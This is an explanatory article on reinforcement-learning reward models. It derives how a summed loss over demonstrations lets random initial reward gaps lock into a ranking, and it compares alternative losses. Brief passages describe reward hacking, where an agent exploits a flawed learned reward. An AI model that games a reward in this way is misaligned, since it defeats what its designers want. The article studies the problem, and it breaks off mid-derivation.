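# Self-reinforcing reward models: how random initial preferences over demonstrations become locked in

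## How a reward model learns from demonstrations and comparisons

A reward model is a learned function that scores behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. The agent's policy maps each situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. When no one can write a good formula for the reward, engineers train a reward model on human examples and judgements and use its scores as the reward.

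Training a self-reinforcing reward model strengthens differences in score that the model had before it saw any evidence for them. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) described one way this can happen in an appendix to *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, a paper about their own training method. A neural network starts from random weights, so it scores some human demonstrations above others by accident. Under one natural-looking training objective, the demonstration that already scores highest gets the strongest push upwards, and the accidental differences can become a fixed ranking. They derived this from a gradient and reported no experiment that measures it.

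Hand-written rewards work for some tasks. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a simulated walker whose reward adds terms for survival and forward movement and subtracts a penalty for control effort. Rewards are harder to write for household tasks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, considered a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. This is usually called reward hacking. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, still call reward design "notoriously difficult".

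Suppose a robot arm has to wipe a table, and a teacher steers it through the job twice by remote control. On the careful run, the sponge covers the whole surface. On the hurried run, it leaves one corner dirty. The arm then tries the job using its own untrained policy and knocks the sponge onto the floor. Each of the three runs is a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. The teacher's two are demonstrations, and the third is an agent trajectory. The reward model scores every step, and the reward of a trajectory is the sum of those scores.

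Demonstrations often differ in quality. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), who ran user studies with a robot arm, describe demonstrations as often noisy, partly because arms with many joints are hard to steer. They also cite research suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drove when demonstrating.

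Suppose that early in training the model gives the careful run a reward of 1, the hurried run 2 and the clumsy run 0. Both demonstrations score higher than the agent's run, as they should, but the hurried run should not score higher than the careful one.

### Comparisons

The simplest thing a teacher can do about this is to look at two trajectories and say which is better. To learn from the answer, the model needs a formula that turns rewards into a predicted answer. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have had since 1952:

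$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)} + e^{R(\tau_2)}}$$

$R(\tau)$ is the reward of trajectory $\tau$, and $\tau_1 \succ \tau_2$ means that the person picks $\tau_1$. The formula gives a probability of $e^1/(e^1+e^0)$, or about 0.73, that the person picks the careful run over the clumsy one. This probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts who wins. They also assumed a 10% chance that any given answer is random, because the formula implies that people almost never err when the gap is large, whereas real raters err at a roughly constant rate.

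Training uses a loss to measure how badly the model predicted the teacher's choice. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice. If the teacher picks the careful demonstration and the model gave that choice a probability of only 0.27, the loss is 1.31. If the two rewards had been swapped, the loss would have been 0.31.

A gradient step then changes the model's parameters slightly, in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If the two rewards could be adjusted directly and independently, the step would raise the chosen run's reward and lower the rejected run's, each in proportion to the probability the model had put on the wrong answer, here 0.73. With a step size of 0.5, the careful run goes from 1 to 1.37 and the hurried run from 2 to 1.63. After a second step the careful run leads, 1.65 to 1.35. Further steps change the rewards less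 and less, because a comparison has the largest effect when the model puts the most probability on the wrong answer.

A real network computes the rewards of all trajectories from the same parameters, so a training step that raises the reward of the careful run also changes the rewards of runs that resemble it. A reward model needs this sharing to generalise to behaviour that no person has judged, but the sharing also means that a mistake about one trajectory can cause mistakes about others.

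### Demonstrations

Comparisons are easy to give, but each provides at most one bit of information, as Bıyık and colleagues point out. A demonstration provides more because it singles out one run from everything the arm could have done. Recovering a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning, which Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. In outline, the algorithm looks for a reward under which the demonstrations are near-optimal, trains a policy on that reward, compares the policy's behaviour with the demonstrations, and adjusts the reward again. Many rewards fit the same demonstrations. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits, as *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, because it makes every behaviour equally good.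 Methods differ mainly in how they choose among these rewards. The widely used maximum-entropy method assumes that the teacher produces a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward.

That assumption is close kin to the Bradley-Terry formula, and Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, made the kinship explicit. They treat many kinds of human feedback, though not all, as a choice from a set of options, $\mathcal{C}$, by a person who is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the probability of an option grows exponentially with its reward. When each option is simply a trajectory, the formula is

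$$P(\tau^* \mid \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau^*)}}{\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta R(\tau)}}$$

This formula is called a softmax in machine learning. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the best option. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. With two options and $\beta = 1$, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. For the three table-wiping runs, $\beta = 1$ gives the careful run a probability of 0.24, the hurried run 0.67 and the clumsy run 0.09. At $\beta = 2$, the hurried run's probability rises to 0.87.

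For a comparison, the options are the two trajectories on the screen. For a demonstration, Jeon and colleagues take the options to be every trajectory the person could have produced, although the person never sees or thinks about this set. The set is also far too large to sum over in most practical problems. Brown and colleagues avoid the sum by comparing only the demonstrations and the trajectories the agent has produced so far, a total of three in the example.

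The formula describes a single choice, but the teacher has supplied two demonstrations, both meant as good. More than one loss can account for both demonstrations. The Sum-of-Choices loss adds up their probabilities, and training pushes the total up. A per-demonstration loss compares each demonstration with the agent trajectories separately. With the rewards above, the summed probability is 0.91, and the separate probabilities are 0.73 for the careful run and 0.88 for the hurried one.

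### An order that nobody supplied

If the rewards of the two demonstrations are swapped, so that the careful run has 2 and the hurried run 1, the summed probability is still 0.91. The separate probabilities are exchanged, but the loss built from them doesn't change, so both losses are the same for the right order and the wrong one. No other interpretation of the data would help, because "these two runs are good" is true under both orders. Baur and colleagues point out more generally that any single type of feedback can leave parts of the reward undetermined. To teach the model that the careful run is better, a teacher has to provide a comparison or a ranking.

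A reward model's weights start as random numbers, so it almost never assigns exactly the same reward to two different trajectories. The difference in reward is an initial preference, which exists before the model is trained on any data about which demonstration is better.

Before training, a reward model puts a pair of equally long runs in the wrong order half the time. The weights of its last layer are typically drawn from a distribution symmetric about zero, so every starting network has an equally probable counterpart with the signs of those weights flipped, which ranks the pair the opposite way. With more demonstrations, the chance of getting the whole order right falls quickly. Eight demonstrations have 8! = 40,320 possible orders, and if all are equally likely, the network starts with the right one once in 40,320 times. On average, it has 14 of the 28 pairs backwards.

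The equal-odds assumption may not hold. Suppose the eight runs differ visibly only in how much of the table stays dirty, and the untrained network's score rises or falls steadily with the amount of dirt. Then the order is either perfect or exactly reversed, each half the time. Real demonstrations probably lie somewhere between this case and the one assumed. In both cases, the average pair is as likely to be ordered wrongly as correctly.

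A random starting point is harmless in most of machine learning because the data soon overwrite it, but a reward model may get data on how to rank demonstrations late or never. Brown and colleagues describe the standard recipe as training on demonstrations first and refining with comparisons afterwards. This makes sense because, in the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the most informative feedback early on and comparisons were later. But a model can then spend the whole first phase with nothing to correct its initial preferences. Lock-in occurs when those preferences persist or grow without evidence.

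### Three ways to learn from one's own ranking

Lock-in through the gradient requires only demonstrations, agent trajectories and the wrong loss. Each gradient step multiplies the push on each demonstration by some factor, and under some losses that factor is larger for demonstrations that already have a higher reward. If the hurried run starts with a higher reward than the careful one, it then gets a stronger push for that reason alone. This can happen even when all the labels are correct and the data never change.

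In self-labelling, the reward model scores a pair of trajectories that no person has judged, records the higher-scoring one as the winner (a pseudo-label), and trains on that record as if a person had supplied it. For the two demonstrations, the hurried run is the winner under the pseudo-label, so the same Bradley-Terry step that corrected the order earlier now widens the gap between their scores from 1 to 1.27. AI-generated feedback differs from self-labelling. In the methods that Yu and colleagues survey under that heading, a separate language or vision model designs the reward or judges the behaviour. That model can also be wrong, but its errors do not come from the reward model's starting weights.

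In iterated reward learning, the reward model's ranking affects which behaviour people get to label, even when their labels are honest. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, the policy trains to maximise the predicted reward, people compare short clips of its behaviour, the reward model trains on their answers, and the cycle repeats. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) uses the same cycle, starting from a random policy. If the hurried run scores higher, the arm may learn to wipe hurriedly, and the teacher then compares clips in which the corner is always dirty. The answers to those comparisons can't reveal that the corner matters. The cycle can also correct errors, because when a policy exploits a mistake in the reward model, the teacher sees the resulting behaviour. Christiano and colleagues report that collecting feedback during training kept the agent from exploiting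 weaknesses in the learned reward.

Brown and colleagues describe only the gradient route. Their training procedure alternates between reward model and policy, but the feedback loop in the appendix would also arise on a fixed set of trajectories. The same appendix also describes an exploration failure that a reader could mistake for lock-in. A teacher demonstrates a middling behaviour B and a better one C, and ranks C above B. The agent starts with a worse behaviour, A, and can reach C only through B. The reward model learns the ranking partly by giving B a lower reward than A, so the agent stays with A. This differs from lock-in because the model's ranking of the two demonstrations is correct and came from the teacher.

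## The derivation of the feedback loop

Brown and colleagues wanted to train a reward model simultaneously on every kind of feedback a teacher can give. The standard method trains on demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards, and they worried that the model might forget what it had learned only from the demonstrations. The method also has no obvious place for a teacher's ranking of several demonstrations. A single formula for the joint probability of all the feedback would deal with both problems, because every training step could then use all the data.

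Their appendix sets up such a formula for a teacher who supplies comparisons and ranked demonstrations. It assumes that the kinds of feedback are independent of each other, so that their probabilities multiply:

$$P(\text{feedback}) = P(\text{demonstrations beat agent}) \times P(\text{ranking}) \times \prod P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)$$

The last factor is the Bradley-Terry probability of each comparison. For the ranking, Brown and colleagues ask only for "something sensible". The first factor is harder because Jeon and colleagues' choice formula describes a person who picks one option, and a teacher who gives two demonstrations has picked two.

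Adding looks like the obvious answer. Suppose an untrained model gives the hurried run a reward of 1 and the careful and clumsy runs 0 each. With $\beta = 1$, the choice formula gives them probabilities of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The probability that the pick is one of the two demonstrations is then 0.79, just as the probability of rolling a five or a six is the sum of the two separate probabilities. If $D$ is the set of demonstrations and $A$ the set of agent trajectories, the general formula is

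$$P_{\text{SoC}} = \frac{\sum_{\tau \in D} e^{R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau \in D} e^{R(\tau)} + \sum_{\tau \in A} e^{R(\tau)}}$$

The Sum-of-Choices loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, here 0.24. It is attractive because with a single demonstration it comes from the ordinary choice formula, and because it can't fall below zero, so an engineer can train until it levels off. Brown and colleagues couldn't do that with their maximum-entropy baseline, whose loss has no lower limit.

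Brown, Ek and Mullins had evidently found the sum natural themselves. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Types of Human Feedback*, an undated poster with preliminary results, they modelled demonstrations by multiplying this sum by a ranking term. The appendix to the 2025 paper lists the same combination among the approaches that look natural but turn out to be deficient.

### The gradient, step by step

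Each training step moves along the negative gradient of the loss. Let $\nabla R(\tau)$ be the gradient of the reward for trajectory $\tau$, the direction in which that reward rises fastest. The derivation rewrites the training step as a weighted sum of these gradients, where the weight on each trajectory shows how hard the step pushes its reward up or down.

Let $T$ be all the trajectories together, demonstrations and agent's, and let $P(\tau \mid S)$ be the probability of $\tau$ under the choice formula when the options are the set $S$. The logarithm of a fraction is a difference of logarithms, so

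$$-L_{\text{SoC}} = \log \sum_{\tau \in D} e^{R(\tau)} - \log \sum_{\tau \in T} e^{R(\tau)}$$

Both terms are logarithms of a sum of exponentials. An identity gives the gradient of any such expression:

$$\nabla \log \sum_{\tau \in S} e^{R(\tau)} = \sum_{\tau \in S} P(\tau \mid S)\, \nabla R(\tau)$$

It follows from two rules of calculus. The derivative of a logarithm is one over its argument, times the derivative of the argument, and the derivative of $e^R$ is $e^R$ times the derivative of $R$. Differentiating the logarithm of the sum therefore multiplies each trajectory's direction by the exponential of its reward, divided by the sum of all the exponentials. That ratio is the trajectory's choice probability. For the two demonstrations, with rewards 1 and 0, the logarithm of the sum is 1.313. If the hurried run's reward rises by 0.01, the logarithm rises by 0.0073, which is 0.73 times as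 much, and 0.73 is the probability of choosing the hurried run over the other demonstration.

Using the identity on both terms gives

$$-\nabla L_{\text{SoC}} = \sum_{\tau \in D} P(\tau \mid D)\, \nabla R(\tau) - \sum_{\tau \in T} P(\tau \mid T)\, \nabla R(\tau)$$

An agent trajectory appears only in the second sum, so its weight is $-P(\tau \mid T)$, while a demonstration appears in both, so its weight is $P(\tau \mid D) - P(\tau \mid T)$. For the hurried run, this difference is 0.731 − 0.576 = 0.155.

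This difference has a simpler form. Removing options from a softmax scales up the probabilities of the remaining ones by a common factor and leaves their ratios alone:

$$P(\tau \mid D) = \frac{P(\tau \mid T)}{P(D \mid T)}$$

Here $P(D \mid T)$ is the summed probability of the demonstrations, 0.788 in the example, and 0.576 divided by 0.788 is indeed 0.731. Rearranged, the same equation says that $P(\tau \mid T)$ equals $P(\tau \mid D)$ times $P(D \mid T)$. Substituting this into the difference gives

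$$P(\tau \mid D) - P(\tau \mid T) = P(\tau \mid D)\,\bigl(1 - P(D \mid T)\bigr) = P(\tau \mid D)\, P(A \mid T)$$

So the weight on a demonstration is the total probability of the agent's trajectories, multiplied by that demonstration's probability in a choice among demonstrations only. For the hurried run, 0.731 times 0.212 is again 0.155. Putting the weights back into the gradient and collecting terms gives the form in which Brown and colleagues state the result:

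$$-\nabla L_{\text{SoC}} = \sum_{a \in A} P(a \mid T) \left( \sum_{d \in D} P(d \mid D)\, \nabla R(d) - \nabla R(a) \right)$$

### What one step does

Suppose, for simplicity, that a step could change the three rewards directly and independently. With a step size of 0.5, the example works out as follows.

| Run | Reward before | Probability among all three | Probability among demonstrations | Weight | Reward after |
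|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried (demonstration) | 1 | 0.58 | 0.73 | +0.155 | 1.077 |
| Careful (demonstration) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.27 | +0.057 | 0.028 |
| Clumsy (agent) | 0 | 0.21 | – | −0.212 | −0.106 |

Training pushes the clumsy run's reward down in proportion to the run's choice probability. This is desirable because the teacher's demonstrations are supposed to beat the agent's trajectories, so a high reward for an agent trajectory is a mistake, and larger mistakes get a stronger push. As the reward falls, the choice probability falls too, and the push shrinks toward zero.

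The total upward push equals the total downward push, and the demonstrations share the upward push in proportion to their choice probabilities. The hurried run gets 73% of it and the careful run 27%, although the teacher presented both simply as good. The split depends only on the reward gap, which is 1 solely because of the random starting weights. If the gap were zero, each run would get half. The step widens the gap to 1.05, so the next split is slightly more lopsided, which Brown and colleagues call "a positive feedback loop".

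This step raises the reward of both demonstrations, and no human or machine has labelled the hurried run as better than the careful one. In self-labelling, the model's ranking becomes a pseudo-label that lowers the reward of the lower-ranked demonstration. Here, the ranking affects the update only through the weights in the gradient.

The loop needs at least two demonstrations. If there is only one, its probability among demonstrations is 1 whatever its reward, so it receives the entire upward push and there is no split between demonstrations to distort.

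The same weights had already appeared in research on language. In *From Language to Programs*, Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to translate instructions into small programs. One instruction might be to move a man in a yellow hat next to a woman in blue. The training data showed only where everyone ended up, so any program with the right outcome counted as correct, including one that moved whoever wore a red shirt, if that happened to be the same man. A standard loss for such data sums the probabilities of all the accepted programs. Its gradient weights each program by its current probability, renormalised over the accepted ones, which is the same quantity as $P(d \mid D)$ with programs in place of demonstrations. Guu and colleagues calculate that if a lucky program starts out 100 times as probable as the right one, it gets about 99% of the gradient weight, and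 the right one may never catch up. A reward gap of 4.6 between two demonstrations gives the same 100-to-1 odds.

Their case is worse than the teacher's in one respect, because most of the accepted programs are wrong, whereas both of the teacher's demonstrations are good and only their order is in question.

### One high reward is enough

This happens because the Sum-of-Choices loss is low whenever any one demonstration has a high reward. If the clumsy run's reward stays at 0 and the hurried run's reaches 5, the loss is below 0.01 whatever reward the careful run has.

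Because the sum consists of exponentials, the quickest way to increase it is to raise the reward that is already highest. Raising the hurried run's reward from 1 to 1.1 adds 0.29 to the sum, while raising the careful run's reward from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.11. Gradient descent follows the steepest direction, so it mostly raises the hurried run's reward. If the two rewards were swapped, it would favour the careful run just as strongly.

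*Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning* (Zombori, Rissaki and colleagues, 2023) studies the same loss in classifiers and gives a similar explanation. It deals with training data that attach several labels to one input, and it distinguishes the different things such a set of labels can mean. Suppose the labels are paths through dangerous terrain. It may be that only one is safe and nobody knows which, that all are safe and the classifier has to find any one of them, or that all are safe and the classifier has to identify every one. The summed loss fits the task of finding any one safe path. A teacher who gives two demonstrations is in the last situation, because the learner should recognise both, and the summed loss doesn't require that.

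Jeon and colleagues' formula also helps show why adding is wrong here. When a person gives several pieces of feedback that are independent given the reward, the formula multiplies their probabilities. A product is high only if every factor is reasonably high, so a likely piece of feedback can't make up for an unlikely one. Jeon and colleagues also describe a case in which adding is right. A robot enters a room with an untrodden carpet and infers that the people there avoid walking on it. The original method for this inference adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the room's present state. The sum is correct because only one of those pasts happened and the robot doesn't know which. With demonstrations there is no such uncertainty, because the teacher produced both, so adding their probabilities wrongly treats them as a single choice.

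### From the gradient to lock-in

Brown and colleagues use the gradient to predict how trained reward models will behave. The model's initial preferences are random, so they are most likely wrong. Training then reinforces them until the model locks in its own ranking. The resulting rewards guide the agent badly for behaviour close to the demonstrations. If the model also generalises from its mistakes, it could be wrong about other behaviour too.

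We can safely assume that the networks start with random preferences over the demonstrations, since Brown and colleagues initialise them in the standard way. If there are several demonstrations and all orders are equally likely, the initial order will most likely be wrong. With only two demonstrations, the loop is as likely to strengthen the right order as the wrong one.

The gradient shows reinforcement only in the limited sense that the demonstration with the higher reward always has the larger weight. If training could adjust each reward separately and no other data interfered, lock-in would follow too, because the higher-reward demonstration would gain more at every step and nothing in the loss could reverse the order. Zombori and colleagues prove a stronger result for a one-layer softmax classifier and a single training example. In the limit, all the probability goes to the allowed answer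 that had the most at the start. They add that their results are approximations for networks with hidden layers.

A real reward model is further from this ideal, because the weights multiply directions in parameter space and each parameter affects many trajectories. The demonstration with the larger weight therefore doesn't necessarily gain more reward. For example, suppose a toy model has one parameter, $\theta$, and its reward is $\theta$ times the area wiped. The careful run wipes 2 units, the hurried run 1 and the clumsy run 0. If $\theta$ starts at −1, the rewards are −2, −1 and 0, which is the reverse of the correct order. The hurried run gets 73% of the upward push, but the only way to increase either demonstration's reward is to raise $\theta$, which increases the careful run's reward twice as much as the hurried run's. With a step size of 0.5, $\theta$ turns positive at the third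 step, and all three runs are then in the correct order.

The outcome changes if the reward is $\theta$ times speed instead. Measured relative to the clumsy run, the hurried run has a speed of 1, the careful run −1 and the clumsy run 0. At $\theta = 0.5$ the hurried run leads the careful run by 1 and again gets 73% of the push. A step in its favour now raises $\theta$ and lowers the careful run's reward, so the gap grows at every step. If $\theta$ had started at −0.5, the careful run would have pulled away in the same way. The outcome therefore depends on which features the network uses. Wiped area separates the demonstrations from the agent's failure and also the better demonstration from the worse one, so the ordinary training signal corrects their ranking. Speed only separates the demonstrations from each other, so the starting value of $\theta$ determines which one pulls ahead. Real networks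 use many features at once, and the gradient formula alone doesn't show which kind will dominate.

Other feedback may also break the loop. The full formula contains a factor for the teacher's ranking, which counteracts the initial order when that order is wrong. The argument for lock-in is therefore strongest when the teacher gives no ranking. In the training procedure of Brown and colleagues, the teacher compares fragments of the agent's own behaviour, not the demonstrations. These comparisons can correct the order of the demonstrations only if the model generalises from the agent's behaviour to the teacher's.

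The claims about consequences are conjecture. The reward model would guide the agent poorly around the demonstrations only if trajectories close to the hurried run inherit its high reward, which is plausible for a network but doesn't follow from the gradient. The agent must also be good enough to reach that region, since an arm that still drops the sponge will improve by imitating either run. The claim about behaviour elsewhere is only that the model "could" be wrong if it generalises from the wrong order. Brown and colleagues say at the start of the appendix that they will show poorer empirical performance as well as undesirable theoretical properties, but they present only the theory.

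## How large the effect is, and which losses reverse it

The gradient shows which demonstration gets the larger push, but not how fast the reward gap grows or whether it becomes large enough to matter before training ends. To calculate both in a simple model, suppose that each trajectory has its own reward, which training can change without affecting the others, and that training follows the gradient continuously instead of in steps. The calculation below starts from Brown and colleagues' gradient, but the rest of it does not come from any published paper.

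### The gap equation

Let $r_1$ be the reward of the demonstration that leads at the start (the hurried run), $r_2$ the reward of the other (the careful run) and $g = r_1 - r_2$ the gap between them. Let $\alpha$ be the total choice probability of the agent's trajectories, the quantity written $P(A \mid T)$ above. Under the Sum-of-Choices loss, each demonstration's reward rises at a rate of $\alpha$ times its probability in a choice among demonstrations. With two demonstrations, those probabilities are $\sigma(g) = 1/(1+e^{-g})$ and $1 - \sigma(g)$. Their difference is $2\sigma(g) - 1$, which equals $\tanh(g/2)$, so

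$$\frac{dg}{dt} = \alpha \tanh\left(\frac{g}{2}\right)$$

The hyperbolic tangent is 0 when the gap is 0 and approaches 1 as the gap grows. It is 0.05 for a gap of 0.1, 0.46 for a gap of 1 and 0.99 for a gap of 5. A nonzero gap, positive or negative, therefore always widens and never changes sign. The factor $\alpha$ shrinks as the model learns to score the demonstrations above the agent's trajectories, which slows the widening.

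A second result is that the difference $e^{-r_2} - e^{-r_1}$ stays constant throughout training, which limits how far the trailing demonstration can rise. For each demonstration, $r$ changes at a rate of $\alpha e^{r}$ divided by the sum of the demonstrations' exponentials, and $e^{-r}$ changes at $-e^{-r}$ times that rate. The factors $e^{r}$ and $e^{-r}$ cancel, so $e^{-r}$ falls equally fast for every demonstration.

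As training continues, $r_1$ grows without limit and $e^{-r_1}$ goes to zero. The constant difference then fixes the final value of $r_2$. If the initial gap is $g_0$, the trailing demonstration can gain at most

$$-\ln\left(1 - e^{-g_0}\right)$$

This ceiling is 2.35 for an initial gap of 0.1, 0.46 for a gap of 1 and 0.007 for a gap of 5. It doesn't depend on the number of agent trajectories or their initial rewards. With more than two demonstrations, the same formula applies to each one's gap to the leader.

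### How far the gap grows before training stalls

The pushes on all trajectories add up to zero, so whatever the demonstrations gain in total, the agent's trajectories lose. Call this total $F$. Combined with the constant difference, it gives the gap at any point in training:

$$\sinh\left(\frac{g}{2}\right) = e^{F/2} \sinh\left(\frac{g_0}{2}\right)$$

For small gaps, $\sinh(g/2)$ is nearly $g/2$, so the gap doubles each time $F$ rises by about 1.4. The table applies the formula to two demonstrations and one agent trajectory. The trailing demonstration and the agent trajectory both start at a reward of 0.

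| Initial gap | Leader's share of the first push | Most the other demonstration can gain | Gap once the agent's reward has fallen by 4 | Loss at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 2.35 | 0.72 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.46 | 4.1 | 0.0002 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 9.0 | 0.000002 |

In the first row, the three rewards end up at 2.41, 1.69 and −4. The hurried run still has a higher reward than the other demonstration, but the gap between them is far smaller than the gap between either one and the dropped sponge. The loss is already 0.001, so further updates are small. Plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 takes roughly 1,200 steps to reach this point. The gap between the demonstrations reaches 5.4 only after about 50 million steps, when the agent's reward has fallen by 10 and the loss is near 2 × 10⁻⁸. In this example, a small initial gap almost stops growing long before one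 demonstration dominates.

With a gap of 5, however, the trailing demonstration gets 0.7% of the first push and can never gain more than 0.007. The initial ranking is fixed from the first step, and more training does little further damage.

Zombori and colleagues saw the same slowness in a small classifier with two allowed answers and one forbidden answer. With the summed loss, training took between 8,374 and 9,906 steps to bring the forbidden answer's probability below 0.0001. One run started with the allowed answers at 13% and 17%, or odds of about 1.3 to 1. By the formula above, those odds would have grown to about 31 to 1 by the time training stopped. So a modest initial preference can become a strong one if training continues to a very low loss.

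The number of agent trajectories also matters, and the example with a single clumsy run understates the effect. Suppose there are 100 agent trajectories, all starting at 0, and the demonstrations again start at 0.1 and 0. The downward push is spread over 100 rewards, so each falls only slightly, and the loss can only become small if the demonstrations' rewards rise a long way. The careful run's reward soon nears its ceiling of 2.35, so most of the further drop in loss has to come from raising the hurried run's reward. When the loss reaches 0.001, the gap is 9.0 instead of 0.72.

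Real agent trajectories resemble each other, so a network would probably lower the rewards of many of them together. If all 100 shared a single reward that fell as fast as one independent trajectory's would, the gap at the same loss would be 2.4. Hundreds of agent trajectories are realistic, since Brown and colleagues' settings for their simulated-cheetah task imply about 220 new ones in each round of training. A small initial gap can therefore grow considerably, and how much it grows depends on how independently the rewards of the agent's failed trajectories can fall.

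### Why the gap may start large

An untrained network's outputs are usually small, but the initial gap between two trajectories can still be large because each trajectory's reward is a sum over many steps. Brown and colleagues used 1,000 steps in two of their environments and 250 in the other two. If the untrained network scores each step of the hurried run 0.005 higher than the corresponding step of the careful run, the gap over 1,000 steps is 5, which is already in the frozen range.

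This assumes that the difference has the same sign at every step. If it varied independently from step to step with a typical size of 0.005, most of it would cancel, and the gap would typically be about 0.16. Real demonstrations probably fall between these two cases. Successive states in a run are similar, and a hurried arm moves fast for most of the run, so if the network happened to score fast movement higher, the difference would have the same sign at most steps.

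Research on untrained classifiers helps show which part of the randomness matters. *Initial Guessing Bias* (Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi, 2023) proves that a deep network's structure can make it assign every input to the same class before training begins. The strength of this bias depends on data preprocessing and on the network's activation functions, pooling and depth. A follow-up, *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025), explains the bias by comparing how much a network's average output varies between random initialisations with how much its output varies between inputs for one initialisation.

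A reward gap can come only from differences in the network's output between inputs. If a network scores every step 3 points too high, it adds the same amount to two equally long runs, so the gap between them doesn't change. A network with strong guessing bias could therefore start with small gaps, provided its output hardly changes from one input to another. Nobody seems to have measured these gaps for reward models, and their size is the main unknown in any estimate of the loop's strength.

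Scaling the rewards gives some control over the effect. Jeon and colleagues multiply every reward in the choice formula by a coefficient $\beta$, so the effective gap $\beta g$ determines the split. For a 1,000-step trajectory, setting $\beta$ to 0.001 is equivalent to comparing average rewards per step, and it would reduce an initial gap of 5 to an effective gap of 0.005. Brown and colleagues leave the coefficient out of this part of their analysis.

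### What other losses do to the gap

The appendix with the Sum-of-Choices loss also describes a Choose-Best-Average loss. It averages the demonstrations' rewards, averages the agent trajectories' rewards, and applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the two averages. This pushes every demonstration's reward up equally, so the initial gap between their rewards doesn't change.

The per-demonstration loss narrows the gap. The push on each demonstration equals the probability that the model wrongly assigns to the agent's side when comparing the agent with that demonstration. If the hurried run has a reward of 1 and the careful run and the agent both have 0, this probability is 0.27 for the hurried run and 0.50 for the careful one, so the careful run's reward rises faster. The pushes become more similar as the two rewards converge, and would be equal if the rewards were equal. The hurried run therefore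 keeps a shrinking lead, and the order stays wrong. Brown and colleagues use this loss in their own method, partly because a low value guarantees that every demonstration scores well against the agent.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning can have either effect, depending on which trajectories enter the normalising sum, the denominator of each demonstration's probability. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) defines this sum over all trajectories that the environment allows, which includes the demonstrations. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the usual workaround for large problems, importance sampling, which draws trajectories from a convenient distribution and corrects for how likely each draw was. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*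 (2025) describes methods that draw them from the policy being trained. The sum may then leave out the demonstrations.

If the demonstrations are left out of the sum of exponentials, the loss is the logarithm of that sum over the agent's trajectories, minus the demonstrations' average reward. With two demonstrations, the loss pushes each one's reward up by a constant one half, so the gap between their rewards doesn't change. The pushes never fade, so the loss has no lower limit. The maximum-entropy baseline that Brown and colleagues ran has this property, which suggests that it left the demonstrations out of the sum.

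If the sum includes the demonstrations, the push on each is one half minus its choice probability among all trajectories. For rewards of 1, 0 and 0, the hurried run has a probability of 0.58, so training actually lowers its reward, while the careful run gets a push of +0.29. The gap equation becomes

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = -(1-\alpha) \tanh\left(\frac{g}{2}\right)$$

This is the Sum-of-Choices equation with the sign reversed and $1 - \alpha$ in place of $\alpha$. The narrowing gets stronger as the demonstrations' rewards rise further above the agent's, and it continues until all the demonstrations have equal rewards. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) includes the demonstration in the sum with the other observed trajectories, which gives the same formula as the per-demonstration loss when there is only one demonstration.

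The table below shows the gap under each loss when the agent's reward has fallen by 4. The rewards start at 1, 0 and 0.

| Loss | Effect on the gap | Gap at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Sum-of-Choices | Widens it | 4.1 |
| Choose-Best-Average | Leaves it unchanged | 1 |
| Maximum-entropy, demonstrations left out of the sum | Leaves it unchanged | 1 |
| Per-demonstration | Narrows it | 0.16 |
| Maximum-entropy, demonstrations included in the sum | Narrows it | Practically 0 |

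None of these losses changes the sign of the gap, because none contains information about the order. But the choice of loss determines the gap's final size, which matters because a policy gains little from following a gap of 0.01.

Zombori and colleagues arrived at one of these losses while looking for a loss that raises the total probability of the allowed answers and preserves the ratios between them. They call it Libra-loss. Written in terms of rewards, it is identical to the maximum-entropy loss with the demonstrations left out of the sum. They prove that, among losses that depend only on the allowed answers' probabilities and treat those answers alike, it is essentially the only one that preserves the ratios in a one-layer softmax classifier. In the test where the summed loss took more than 8,000 steps, Libra-loss took 14, because its gradient doesn't shrink.

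They also compare a family of losses, proposed by Guu and colleagues, that lies between the summed loss and one that treats all allowed answers equally. The weight on each allowed answer is proportional to its probability raised to a power $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. For two demonstrations, the gap equation is

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = \tanh\left(\frac{\gamma g}{2}\right) - (1-\alpha)\tanh\left(\frac{g}{2}\right)$$

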